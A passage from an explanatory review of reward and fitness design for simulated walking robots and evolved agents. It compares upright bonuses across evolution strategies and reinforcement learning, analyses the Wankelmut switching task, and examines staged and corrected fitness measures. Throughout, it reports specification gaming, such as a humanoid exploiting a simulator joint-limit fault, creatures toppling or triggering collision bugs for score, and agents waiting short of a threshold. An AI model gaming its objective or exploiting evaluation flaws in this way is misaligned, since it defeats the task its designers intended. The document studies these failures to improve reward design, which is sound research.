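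The humanoid exploited a fault in the simulator. When a joint goes past its limit, PyBullet applies a torque to push it back. The humanoid drove its joints against their limits for several time steps and then reversed its motors, so that their torque added to the simulator's. The combined force launched it towards the destination in a physically impossible jump, and it then fell over.

Under the standard reward, a humanoid that falls early loses most of the 2,000 points it could have earned from the bonus. With the ant's bonus of 0.01, it loses at most 10. That may be why the jump appeared only after the redesign, although the researchers did not test this. To discourage the jump, they added a penalty for pushing joints past their limits, whereas Cheney and colleagues had changed the physics when their soft-bodied creatures vibrated across the floor. A penalty leaves the fault in the physics,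 so its weight must be large enough to outweigh any speed the jump gains.

The researchers then raised the humanoid's bonus to 0.75 to encourage sturdier behaviour. They also deducted 0.1 for every radian by which the robot faced away from its target, which helped it learn to turn. The resulting six-term reward worked well in most runs.

| Robot | Standard bonus | Redesigned bonus | Other terms in the redesigned reward, besides speed |
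|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.0 | None | None |
| Walker2D | 1.0 | None | None |
| Half-cheetah | 1.0 | None | Joints at their limits |
| Ant | 1.0 | 0.01 | Joints at their limits, stall cost |
| Humanoid | 2.0 | 0.75 | Joints at their limits, stall cost, pushing joints over their limits, heading |

The ant is the clearest example of how the same kind of reward term can do harm at one weight and help at another. With a bonus of 1.0 it usually stood still, and with a bonus of 0.01 it walked in every run. But the redesign also cut the stall cost to a tenth and removed the electricity cost and the penalty for falling. The researchers chose each new term after seeing what had gone wrong with the previous version, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the smaller bonus.

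Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with TD3 and varied only the bonus, using values of 0, 1 and 5. They repeated each experiment ten times and left the bonus out when they tested the finished controllers. The default value of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus the robot fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. A bonus of 1 therefore worked for TD3, although the OpenAI-ES robots mostly stood still at that value.

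How a controller drives its motors also affects whether it gets stuck standing still. Reda and colleagues compared controllers that set torques with controllers that set a target angle for each joint and leave a simple feedback rule to hold it. With target angles, a robot can stand by outputting the same angles at every time step. This is easy to learn and earns the bonus, so these controllers got stuck more often, especially on Walker2D. The researchers avoided the problem without changing the reward by first training Walker2D from a wider range of starting postures, then switching to the normal starting posture once it had a basic gait.

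### The same rewards under another learner

Pagliuca and colleagues then trained PPO with the rewards they had designed for OpenAI-ES. PPO did much worse than with the standard rewards on every robot except the humanoid. The hopper and Walker2D never began to improve. The half-cheetah and the ant improved at first, but then learning became unstable and both their reward and distance fell. The researchers concluded that PPO needs a large bonus, near the standard size, to start improving and to avoid this instability. The humanoid's result is consistent with this, since its redesigned reward was the only one that still had a substantial bonus.

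PPO therefore looked better by distance under the standard rewards, while OpenAI-ES looked better on most of the robots under the redesigned ones. Pagliuca and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs a reward tuned for each method. Many later studies still use the same rewards for every method. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) does this too, though it uses three different ones.

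Two of the three researchers later tested the effect of the bonus. In *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Milano and Nolfi (2022) trained controllers with and without it, using OpenAI-ES, PPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic). TD3 has a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same situation. SAC has a stochastic policy, which picks actions partly at random, and it earns extra reward for keeping them random. Milano and Nolfi ran each condition ten times and published box plots of the distance the best controllers travelled. The results for the PyBullet hopper and Walker2D were as follows.

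| Method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Improves |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some hopper runs | Improves |
| SAC | Walks in most runs | Similar average distance, with less spread between runs |

The results were different on a third task, Bipedal Hardcore. All four methods learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it, so the harm is not limited to evolution strategies. Milano and Nolfi think the bonus helps when a method cannot discover walking without it and hinders the method when it can. This explanation fits their results well, but it gives designers little guidance in advance, because they can only find out which case applies by running the method without the bonus.

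Their results for OpenAI-ES support the earlier finding but do not replicate it independently, since Milano and Nolfi worked on both papers. The evidence from Mania and colleagues is independent. So is the evidence from Reda and colleagues on TD3, and both groups that tested TD3 found that it did better on Walker2D with a bonus of 1 than with none.

### Does noise in the actions explain the difference?

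Pagliuca and colleagues attribute the difference between OpenAI-ES and PPO to noise. An evolution strategy explores by changing the weights between trials, so within a trial the robot's actions can be almost exactly repeatable. This makes it easy for the robot to stand still. It can also learn to walk without first becoming good at not falling.

PPO explores by adding random noise to the actions themselves. Milano and Nolfi report that the standard deviation of this noise was close to 1.0 at the start of training, about a hundred times that of the noise in the OpenAI-ES robots. A robot whose joints jerk at random cannot freeze. It has to learn to stay up before it can make progress in walking, and the bonus rewards it for doing so. Mania and colleagues similarly guessed in 2018 that designers had probably included the bonuses to help stochastic policies, which keep moving anyway.

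Results from two video games partly support the idea. Milano and Nolfi found that OpenAI-ES players of Centipede and Breakout moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game. PPO players, whose actions were too noisy to hold an exact position, learned to move around and intercept the ball in Breakout. Staying put worked better than moving around in Centipede but worse in Breakout. So a method with little noise can use very simple strategies, but whether this is an advantage depends on the task.

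The comparison of four methods fits the hypothesis less well. TD3 benefited from the bonus despite its deterministic policy, while SAC usually did not need it despite its stochastic one. Milano and Nolfi concluded that the methods must also differ in how well they explore, regardless of policy type. But the labels "deterministic" and "stochastic" may be misleading, because TD3 adds noise to its actions during training. Reda and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as much as in the OpenAI-ES robots. The amount of noise during training could therefore matter even if the type of policy does not.

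A direct test would keep the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of action noise and whether there is a bonus. If the hypothesis is right, an evolution strategy with very noisy actions should stop standing still when it gets the bonus and should struggle to start walking when it doesn't. A reinforcement learner with very little noise should stand still with the bonus and start walking without difficulty when there is none.

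Milano and Nolfi carried out part of this test. They trained the PyBullet hopper, Walker2D and humanoid using OpenAI-ES with no action noise, with noise of 0.01, and with adjustable noise that started near 1.0, as in PPO. The small noise improved performance on the hopper and the humanoid but did not significantly change it on Walker2D. The large noise made performance significantly worse on all three. This agrees with the claim that strong noise makes walking harder to learn. The experiment varied only the noise, so it does not show whether the bonus would then have helped.

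*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) shows that a finer version of the test is practical. Its experiments used five noise levels, with variances from 0.01 to 100, on three MuJoCo robots. One method added the noise to the actions and the other to the weights, and the researchers then measured how well each controller worked without noise. A middle level of weight noise gave the best noise-free controllers. Training each robot with and without an upright bonus at every noise level would test the hypothesis.

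Any such test would also have to control for discounting, which reinforcement learners usually apply, often with γ = 0.99, and OpenAI-ES does not. At that value, a bonus of 1 per time step for a full trial is worth only about 100 points at the start instead of 1,000. Take again the walker that earns 1.7 points per time step until it falls, against 1 for standing. With an undiscounted total it has to stay up for 589 of the 1,000 time steps to win. With discounting it wins if

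$$1.7\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{\tau}}{1-0.99} > 100$$

where τ is the time step at which it falls, and this holds from τ = 89 onwards. A mediocre walker that loses to a motionless robot under OpenAI-ES can therefore beat it under PPO, with no difference in noise at all. If the bonus is 5 instead of 1, the walker has to last 209 time steps, which agrees at least in direction with the robot that stood still when Reda and colleagues raised the bonus to 5.

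Discounting could explain why robots trained with PPO don't just stand still, but it doesn't explain why PPO fails without the bonus. The noise hypothesis explains that failure better. Scoring an evolution strategy on the discounted total reward could help distinguish the two explanations. If its robots then walk under the standard reward, discounting is at least part of the reason PPO's robots don't stand still.

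Training with PPO does not always prevent a robot from standing still. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a PPO-trained MuJoCo ant ran well from most starting positions, but from a few it stood upright and barely moved for the whole trial. Its reward combined speed, an upright bonus, and penalties for effort and contact. An average over many trials can hide a few such failures because a stalled ant still receives the full upright bonus.

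### Upright bonuses in recent work

Designers still use these bonuses, mostly in reinforcement learning. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system that trains walking robots from human motion, gives a constant reward per time step to discourage early falls and keep the total reward positive. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses a reward closer to the redesigned ant's. In one of its walking tasks, the robot gets 2 points for every distance milestone it passes and only a very small constant reward for surviving, so that progress remains the main source of reward.

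An evolution strategy can also work with a survival bonus if standing still is penalized. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) describes a 15 kg four-legged robot whose reward combined a survival bonus with penalties for missing a target speed and for using energy. A robot that stands when it should be moving receives the speed penalty at every time step. A separate controller kept the body balanced, so a robot trying a new gait was less likely to fall and lose the rest of its bonus.

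Some designers now have language models write the reward, and a payment for standing can get in under another name. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists among its failures a humanoid reward written by Anthropic's model Claude. Leaving out the penalties, it is

$$3.5\,\tanh(v)\,q_{u}\,q_{h} + 1.0\,q_{u} + 0.8\,q_{h} + 0.5\,q_{z}$$

where v is forward speed and the q's measure how upright the robot is, how well it faces its target and whether its torso is at the right height. The paper's diagnosis is that speed counts only when posture and heading are already good, and that large penalties for instability then swamp it, so a robot gets little reward for its first attempts at walking. The successful humanoid reward in the same paper kept speed as a separate term.

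The formula's second weakness is that it rewards standing still, because the last three terms are not multiplied by speed. If each q has a maximum of 1, a humanoid that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 points per time step, slightly more than PyBullet's bonus of 2.0.

Because the two families of methods respond so differently to shaping terms, a designer can also use them in sequence for different tasks. *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies* (2025) first trains a controller with SAC on a surrogate reward, a substitute that is easier to learn from, and then refines it with an evolution strategy. The robot is a double pendulum that has to swing up and balance, so the experiment does not show whether the same sequence would keep a walking robot from standing still.

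## Rewards for intermediate steps

A bonus for staying upright rewards something that walking depends on. Designers also reward parts of the task itself, such as reaching an object before carrying it home, to get round the bootstrap problem. Suppose a task has three steps, and one random controller in twenty manages each step once it has managed the one before. Only one in 8,000 completes all three, so a first generation of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one that does. But around five of the 100 manage the first step. If that step earns points, selection can copy those five, and their descendants need to discover only one more step at a time.

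A controller rewarded for intermediate steps can collect the points for one step and never go on to the next. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) tried four ways of rewarding progress on a task small enough that the value of each behaviour can be worked out by hand.

### Climb, turn, descend, repeat

The agent lives on a line of N cells. Each cell i has a quality, which rises along an S-shaped curve from almost −1 at one end to almost 1 at the other:

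$$\text{quality}[i]=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{4(i-N/2)}{N}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function. At each time step the agent senses the quality of the cells to its left and right, then moves by at most one cell. It starts in an "uphill" state and should climb. When it reaches a cell whose quality is at least Θ_max, the simulator changes the state to "downhill", and when it reaches one at or below Θ_min, the state changes back. The agent's sensors do not report the state, so it has to remember which way to go. Schmickl and colleagues called the task Wankelmut, German for fickleness.

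A hand-written program of a few lines solves the task perfectly. It stores one bit, steps towards the higher or lower reading depending on that bit, and flips the bit at the thresholds. The researchers used this program as their benchmark. They wanted evolution to find a reactive controller of the same kind, one that chooses its direction from what it senses and so would work on a gradient of any length or steepness.

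Their fitness function was a weighted sum of three terms:

$$F = w_{switch}R_{switch}+w_{cum}R_{cum}+w_{ins}R_{ins}$$

- R_switch is the number of correct switches during the trial.
- R_cum adds up quality × state over all time steps, with the state counted as 1 for uphill and −1 for downhill. An agent that should be climbing gains points in high cells and loses them in low ones, and the reverse holds for an agent that should be descending.
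- R_ins is quality × state at the last time step only.

The researchers evolved two types of network, each with 11 neurons. One was a layered network with some feedback connections in the middle and 41 genes. The other was a continuous-time recurrent network with 143 genes, in which any neuron can connect to any other and each changes its activity at its own rate. A genetic algorithm ran for 300 generations with a population of 150. It used roulette-wheel selection, carried the best genome unchanged into the next generation, and did not combine parents. Trials normally lasted 250 time steps, and the researchers ran each setting 30 times.

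| Score | w_switch, w_cum, w_ins | Layered network | Continuous-time network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1, 0, 0 | Pre-programmed oscillation | Pre-programmed oscillation |
| Cumulative | 0, 1, 0 | Waited just short of a threshold | The same, less effectively |
| Instant + Switch | 100, 0, 0.01 | Set off correctly and turned once, but never turned back | Fast zigzags, starting the wrong way in one environment |
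| Cumulative + Switch | 100, 0.01, 0 | Turned once, but never turned back | Oscillation that ignored the gradient |

None of the four scores produced the full reactive cycle in either network.

### Agents that ran on a timetable

In the first experiment, only switches earned points, and the high end of the line was always on the same side. Both networks soon reached very high scores. When Schmickl and colleagues flipped the gradient and reran the best controllers, the agents set off in the wrong direction and eventually stopped oscillating. Their moves followed a fixed timetable that the sensors influenced only slightly, which had been enough to score highly because the environment never changed.

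The researchers therefore ran every genome twice, once with the high end on the left and once with it on the right, and compared taking the mean of the two scores with taking the minimum. Suppose a timetable agent makes 20 switches in one environment and none in the other, while a clumsy reactive agent makes 6 in each. The timetable agent scores higher on the mean, 10 to 6, but lower on the minimum, 0 to 6. Taking the minimum put more pressure on the networks to react, and the researchers used it for all later comparisons, but it still did not produce a reactive controller.

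One possible reason is that an agent loses only one switch by starting in the wrong direction. On an illustrative line of 20 cells with thresholds at a quality of ±0.9, a perfect agent starts in the middle and reaches the upper threshold in 6 steps. Each crossing after that takes 12 steps, so it makes 21 switches in 250 time steps. An agent that moves back and forth between the same two cells but starts in the wrong direction reaches the low end first, which earns nothing, and then makes 20 switches. An agent that always starts to the left therefore makes 21 switches in one environment and 20 in the flipped one, and its minimum score is 95 per cent of the best possible.

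A wrong start matters more in shorter trials. In 56 time steps, the perfect agent in this example makes five switches and the wrong starter makes four. Schmickl and colleagues repeated the last of their four regimes with 56 time steps, hoping to force the networks to react. The continuous-time networks kept oscillating rapidly. In one environment, the best layered network started the wrong way and then oscillated. In the other, it moved slowly towards the threshold and never turned back.

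They tested these controllers on a new gradient with its peak in the middle and a low point at each end. An agent starting at the left end has to move right to climb, and one starting at the right end has to move left. Some controllers oscillated properly between one end and the middle, but none did so from both ends.

Even a controller with a perfect score needs a test of this kind. Schmickl and colleagues point out that an agent could read its sensors once, identify which of the two training environments it was in, and then follow one of two stored timetables. It would get a perfect score in both orientations but fail on any longer line.

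### Why waiting pays

The cumulative score was meant to make the task easier to start on by immediately rewarding every step in the right direction. Instead, the agents stopped just before the threshold and stayed there for the rest of the trial. They scored significantly higher than the hand-written program that solves the task.

For example, on the same 20-cell line, the last cell before the upper threshold has a quality of 0.84. An agent that moves to that cell and stays there collects 0.84 at nearly every time step, or about 209 points in 250 steps.

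When an agent crosses the threshold, the program reverses its state while it is still at the top. The agent loses points on the first half of its descent, when it is in high cells but should be in low ones, and earns them back on the second half. The curve is symmetric, so the two halves cancel, apart from the cell where the switch takes place. The agent gains or loses 0.91 points for that cell, depending on whether the program changes the state before or after scoring. A perfect agent therefore ends the trial with between −19 and 19 points, at least 190 fewer than an agent that waits.

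In this example, waiting is the best possible strategy under the cumulative score, so a better search would only find it sooner. Schmickl and colleagues called it a "cheap trick". A referee whose report accompanies the 2021 journal version, *Wankelmut*, objected to the phrase and argued that incorrect behaviour means something is missing from the experimental design. The calculation supports the referee, because the term rewards being near the threshold and nothing in the score rewards crossing it.

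### How much a step should be worth

The two mixed scores gave 100 points for each switch and multiplied the position term by only 0.01, which was enough to stop the waiting. The next table shows the combined cumulative score for four behaviours on the 20-cell line.

| Agent | Switches | R_cum | Score with weights 100 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits one cell short of the upper threshold | 0 | 209 | 2.1 |
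| Crosses the upper threshold and stays there | 1 | −219 | 97.8 |
| Crosses it, descends, and waits one cell short of the lower threshold | 1 | 199 | 102.0 |
| Cycles without a mistake | 21 | −19 to 19 | About 2,100 |

For the first agents that cross the threshold to beat the waiting ones, w_switch has to be about 430 times w_cum. These first agents probably do not come back, and they lose points at every time step they spend at the top. A perfect agent would beat a waiting one if w_switch were only about ten times w_cum, but evolution rarely jumps from waiting to perfect cycling. Schmickl and colleagues made w_switch 10,000 times as large as w_cum, well above the required ratio.

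The weight on the position term, w_cum, may be too low. Once an agent has crossed the upper threshold, this term is supposed to lead it down to the lower one. But an agent that descends scores 102.0 and one that stays at the top scores 97.8, an advantage of only about 4 per cent under roulette-wheel selection. If w_cum were 0.1, the two would score 120 and 78, and the waiting agent would still be far behind at 21.

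The guidance from the instant term was weaker still. It could change the score by at most 0.01 in either direction, so with one switch each, an agent that finished at the bottom had about 100.01 points and one that finished at the top about 99.99. This term could safely have been much larger. When an agent crosses a threshold, R_ins drops from about 0.84 to −0.91, because the state has changed sign. The 100 points for the switch outweigh that drop as long as w_ins is below about 57. With a weight of 50, an agent would score 42 just before the upper threshold, 54 just after it and 142 just before the lower one, so each stage of the cycle would pay more than the last. (R_ins is also what potential-based shaping leaves in the total when the final potential is not corrected, which is why waiting longer earns nothing extra.)

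Nobody seems to have tried these weights. They might help with the stall in the layered networks, which turned once but never turned back. They would help little with the continuous-time networks, because an agent that zigzags on a fixed schedule already makes nearly all the switches.

### Does the task defeat plain evolution?

Based on these failures, Schmickl and colleagues claimed that any other evolutionary method will also fail unless it favours modular networks, meaning networks with separate parts for separate functions, and protects the functions that have already evolved. They argue that the task needs an uphill module, a downhill module and a switch, and that the modules and the switch are useless without each other. The uphill walk evolved easily, but they suspect that mutations towards a downhill walk destroy the connections that produced the uphill one.

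To rule out the alternative explanation that the networks were too small or had the wrong connections, the researchers built two networks by hand that perform the task reactively, and made sure that the networks they evolved could contain at least one of them. The hand-built networks performed well but turned too late in one of the two environments. The researchers then evolved a population starting from the weights of one of these networks, and report that it reached optimal behaviour in both environments.

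The encoding was therefore sufficient, and evolution could improve a solution when it started near one. The failure from random weights must have come from the search, which includes the scores, selection method, mutations and number of trials, as well as any lack of modularity. The experiments didn't separate these factors. They included no method that encourages modularity, so they couldn't test the proposed remedy. The referee who disliked "cheap tricks" also raised this, and suggested running the modularity methods that the paper cites. One alternates between tasks from one generation to the next, and another penalizes each connection.

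The refined network is slight evidence against the explanation. According to Schmickl and colleagues, evolution "flattened" the hand-built design by adding links between its nodes, so the better network was apparently less modular. Modules could still matter for reaching a solution from random weights, but the finished controller did not need to keep them fully separate.

The claim also covers far more than the evidence, which comes from one genetic algorithm and two networks of 11 neurons. Schmickl and colleagues thought one might expect an exhaustive search over small programs, or genetic programming, to solve something this simple. They predicted that genetic programming would get stuck in the same local optima, but left testing this for later experiments. The abstract of *Wankelmut* presents the prediction more carefully, as a conclusion from the team's observations. Two of the referees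 complained that the paper's results were the same as in 2016. One asked for a scientific conclusion in place of speculation about destroyed connections, but accepted the revised version.

No other group seems to have published an attempt at the task. These particular set-ups failed in all their runs, and at least two of the scores had weaknesses of their own.

### Staged fitness

One response to the difficulty is staged, or incremental, fitness, in which the designer orders the steps and counts each one toward fitness only when the controllers are ready for it. The designer can do this within a trial or over the course of evolution.

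Within a trial, the designer can score a controller as

$$F=n+p,\qquad 0\le p<1$$

where n is the number of steps it has completed and p is its progress towards the next one when the trial ends. A robot that waits at the brink of the next step has a p close to 1, but completing the step is worth a full point, so no amount of partial progress outweighs it. The score that combined switches with final position has this form, except that progress was worth about one ten-thousandth of a step. That is enough for selection by rank, but under a roulette wheel it hardly changes the odds.

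Once the population reaches a set standard, the designer can either replace the score for one step with a score for the next or keep the score and make the environment harder. In both cases, each stage begins with controllers that can already do most of what it requires, so their scores differ and selection can favor the better ones.

The drawback is that each stage can undo the last. Wankelmut is a particularly bad case because its two skills are opposites. If a designer rewarded climbing for 100 generations and descending for the next 100, the second stage would favour exactly the mutations that reverse the first. The designer can guard against this by continuing to test the earlier skill, as the minimum over two environments does for left and right, or by freezing the connections that produce it. *Wankelmut* objects that this protection requires prior knowledge of the solution, which evolution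 was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is fair, but a designer who mainly wants a working robot may be happy to supply that knowledge.

An easy first stage can also leave the robot with a habit that later stages have to break. Wales and colleagues argue that a score based on sensor readings needs a progression from simple to complex environments, although each of their own runs used only one labyrinth. Their simulated Khepera robots show how such a progression could go wrong. Robots that evolved in a labyrinth with only right-angled bends often made a U-turn at one of the first bends and another at the next obstacle, so they shuttled up and down a single corridor. According to the researchers, a robot that only ever meets turns of 90 or 180 degrees can turn blindly towards the nearest opening, whereas bends at many different angles force it to keep reading its sensors while it turns.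 Robots that evolved in the labyrinth with varied angles could handle a dead end they had never met before.

### Comparing scores on one task

Wankelmut varies the rewards for progress within one formula. A few researchers have instead compared whole classes of fitness function to find out whether specifying more of the solution in the function produces better controllers.

In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) took four of Nelson and colleagues' seven classes of fitness function. They evolved simulated robots with NEAT, an algorithm that adds neurons and connections to a network and adjusts its weights. The tasks included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal, once or periodically. They then measured how well the best controllers could adapt and how quickly each run had converged, and compared controllers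 across the classes. The cross-class comparison was needed because a controller's score under its own fitness function doesn't show how it compares with a controller evolved under a different one.

They concluded that more prior knowledge can make a task simpler to evolve, and that researchers should consider the class of fitness function when they compare studies. A robot that evolved under a detailed score may have solved an easier problem than one scored only on the result. In the Wankelmut paper a year later, which Hamann wrote with two others, the extra knowledge in the score did not help enough. The two results are compatible, since a term that encodes knowledge about the task can still reward the wrong part of it.

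In *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis (2006) of the Technical University of Crete compared three classes of fitness function on a real robot. They built a small two-wheeled vehicle with a sonar sensor in front, an infrared sensor on each side and a compass. It had to drive to a target in a 3.7 by 4.5 metre arena without hitting the obstacles. Its controller was a set of fuzzy rules, which use loose categories such as "close" or "far left" to choose the speed of each wheel. An expert wrote the rules, which stayed fixed while evolution adjusted only the numbers that define the categories, such as how near an obstacle must be to count as "close".

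The aggregate score measured only how near the robot finished to the target compared with where it started. The behavioural score ignored the target and paid for speed and clear sensors:

$$f=\text{mean}(v_L,v_R)\,(a_F+a_L+a_R)$$

Here the v's are the wheel speeds, and each a is a sensor's reading divided by its maximum range, so 1 means no obstacle is in view. The tailored score added the distance measure to the three sensor readings. The researchers evolved controllers for 80 generations under each score, with 30 seconds of real driving per controller, then tested the best ones for a minute each on four courses.

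The researchers judged the result by an efficiency measure with four parts: nearest distance to the target, time taken to reach it, average clearance and average speed. Each part compares a robot with the best of the three robots, so the maximum total is 4.

| | Aggregate | Behavioural | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance, course 1 | 64 mm | 65 mm | 48 mm |
| Nearest distance, course 2 | 42 mm | 59 mm | 43 mm |
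| Nearest distance, course 4 | 125 mm | 111 mm | 122 mm |
| Efficiency, course 1 | 3.732 | 3.567 | 4.000 |
| Efficiency, course 2 | 3.715 | 3.583 | 3.700 |
| Efficiency, course 3 | 3.837 | 3.816 | 3.681 |
| Efficiency, course 4 | 3.859 | 3.981 | 3.778 |
| Mean efficiency | 3.786 | 3.737 | 3.790 |

The table leaves out the distances for course 3 because the paper prints the same measurements for courses 2 and 3. The efficiency scores for the two courses differ, so one set of measurements must be a copying error.

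Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009), in *Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles*, published the same experiment again and concluded that the tailored function suits this kind of navigation best, though its lead over the aggregate function is 0.004 out of 4. They also wrote that the behavioural function gave the worst results in most cases, but this depends on a figure of 3.771 for the behavioural robot on course 4. The 2006 paper has 3.981, which matches the measurements in both papers. With that figure, the behavioural robot was worst on two courses, in the middle on course 3, and best on course 4.

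The efficiency measure also shares some terms with the scores it is used to evaluate. Clearance and speed, the two things the behavioural function rewards, make up half of the efficiency total. The behavioural function ranked first when Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis left out the distance to the target, but the tailored function ranked first when they left out any one of the other three parts.

The differences between the three robots are small, and neither paper reports repeating the evolution, so chance could account for the ranking. The fixed rules are probably the main reason for the similarity. They used the robot's heading error (the angle between its course and the target) to steer it towards the target, whatever the score rewarded. This explains how a robot whose score did not include the target could stop within 11 cm of it.

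For the same reason, the good result for the aggregate function is weak evidence about tasks that start from random networks. Doitsidis and colleagues take it as a sign that measuring only success or failure may be enough, but the final distance gives partial credit to a robot that gets halfway, much like the instant term in Wankelmut. The researchers also found that some robots got stuck against obstacles and could not finish the trial, so they penalized any robot whose average sensor reading fell below 0.3. This added a term about how the robot drove to all three scores, including the one meant to contain the least prior knowledge.

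Wales and colleagues did start from random networks, and the choice of score made more difference in their experiments. Scoring only the area covered gave consistent success in the right-angled labyrinth but not in the other two, where robots often got stuck in corners. When the score included centredness, only one of the four runs in the right-angled labyrinth produced a controller that ever completed a course.

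## Penalties and corrected measures

When an unwanted strategy scores highest, a designer can change what the score measures, or keep the measure and add a penalty for the behaviour. Doitsidis and colleagues penalised their vehicles for getting stuck against obstacles. Either change alters the fitness function, so another unwanted strategy can then score highest.

### Creatures that fell and creatures that jumped

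The simulated creatures in Karl Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) had bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. Body and controller evolved together. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount his first attempt to evolve movement on land. A creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

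When a rigid, uniform tower of height H topples, its centre moves H/2 sideways. Over a trial of T seconds, this contributes an average speed of

$$\frac{H}{2T}$$

so in ten seconds a 2 m tower gets 0.1 m/s and a 10 m tower gets 0.5 m/s, without any control at all. A mutation that lengthens the body is enough to raise the score.

Sims gave each creature time to fall or settle before scoring began, so movement from an initial unaided fall no longer counted. A tower that balanced through the settling period and then pushed itself over might still get credit for its fall, though Lehman and colleagues mention no such creature.

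If the body is fixed, H is the same for every controller, which limits the reward from falling. A robot 1 m tall gains about 0.05 m/s by toppling in a 10-second trial and 0.005 m/s in a 100-second trial. Lengthening the trial is therefore a reasonable remedy for a fixed body, but an evolving body could offset the change by growing taller. A robot with a fixed body can still converge on falling, as Walker2D did without an upright bonus.

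Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, also described a system that evolves bodies and controllers together. In the jumping experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount, Krčah scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The evolved creatures were typically about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, the system produced a static tower, which scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

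Krčah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been closest to the ground at the start. A static tower scores nothing because its lowest block stays on the floor. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up above the head.

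The measure failed because the block that is lowest at the start need not be lowest later. If the pole has length L, turning upside down raises its foot to about L, so a pole of roughly 70 cm would be enough for a tenfold gain on a 7 cm jump. The heavy head supplies the energy. If a head of mass M and a foot of mass m exchange heights, the creature releases

$$(M-m)\,g\,L$$

of potential energy (g is the acceleration due to gravity), which is positive whenever the head is heavier than the foot.

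The next table compares Krčah's two measures with two possible repairs. The creatures are illustrative, and all scores are in centimetres.

| Measure | 15 cm jumper | 60 cm static tower | 70 cm pole with a heavy head | Crouching body that stands up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity (Krčah) | 14.5 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest (Krčah) | 7 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
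| Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rise of the centre of gravity after the body leaves the ground | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the measure in the bottom row rewards jumping and nothing else, and even it depends on the simulator being accurate. When Sims evolved jumping, some creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. These creatures would score very well on the bottom-row measure. Patches to the simulator stopped such exploits.

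When a robot's body and starting posture are fixed, its centre of gravity always starts at the same height, so that height doesn't affect the ranking. The robot therefore can't gain an advantage by being built as a static tower, although it can still score by stretching. The problem with the lowest-block measure still applies. A legged robot scored on the height of its feet can lie on its back and put them in the air, because the score uses one part of the body to represent the whole.

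### From snakes to legs

*Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (Li, Kong and Kriegman, 2024) had more success with an added term. Its simulated robots had jointed bones inside soft tissue. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which adapts the size and direction of its random changes to what has worked, produced 64 bodies per generation. PPO, rather than evolution, trained a single neural network to control all the bodies, and each body's fitness was the best result it achieved during that training.

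On flat ground, the population evolved into fast snakes with two joints, the fewest that Li and colleagues allowed in a valid design. They extended the run to 100 generations to see whether legs would emerge, but none did.

They then measured p, the proportion of the body within 5 cm of the ground. At each time step they subtracted p from the reward that trained the controller, and at the end of the trial they divided the body's fitness by the average of p:

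$$r'_t=r_t-p_t,\qquad F'=\frac{F}{\bar p}$$

The bodies became less snake-like and had more joints. The best design lifted its body off the ground and moved on legs. Li and colleagues ran each condition only twice. To check whether the bodies themselves had improved, they froze the evolved bodies and the initial random ones, trained a new controller for each group from scratch, and found that the evolved bodies did significantly better.

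Every trial had 100 time steps, so subtracting p ranks controllers the same way as a bonus for the proportion of the body above 5 cm. Such a bonus resembles the upright bonus, which robots collected by standing still. But here the original reward already discouraged standing still, because a robot that moved less than 1 mm in a time step lost as many points as 10 cm of travel would earn.

Dividing the distance travelled by p, the fraction of the body within 5 cm of the ground, also means that a body that travels no distance scores zero however tall it is. A snake that travels 4 m with 80 per cent of its body near the ground scores 4/0.8 = 5. A legged robot with 20 per cent near the ground needs only a little more than 1 m to beat it. Dividing by p could also reward thick bodies, because a slab 10 cm thick has half its volume within 5 cm of the ground and a slab 20 cm thick has only a quarter.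 A robot with a fixed body can reduce p only by changing its posture or gait.

Another part of the reward has a potential loophole. A robot gains points for moving away from its starting point and loses them for moving back, but Li and colleagues capped the loss at the equivalent of 1 mm per time step. A robot that rocks 2 cm forward and 2 cm back therefore gains 1.9 cm of reward per cycle without going anywhere. A robot that travels steadily at the same speed gains 4 cm in the same time, which may be why the researchers report no rocking.

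The ground also affected which bodies evolved. With the original fitness function, a surface full of small potholes produced longer, more complex robots, often with broad feet that pushed and pulled against the walls of the holes. On a slope, the best bodies were slightly more complex than the snakes.

### Charging for collisions

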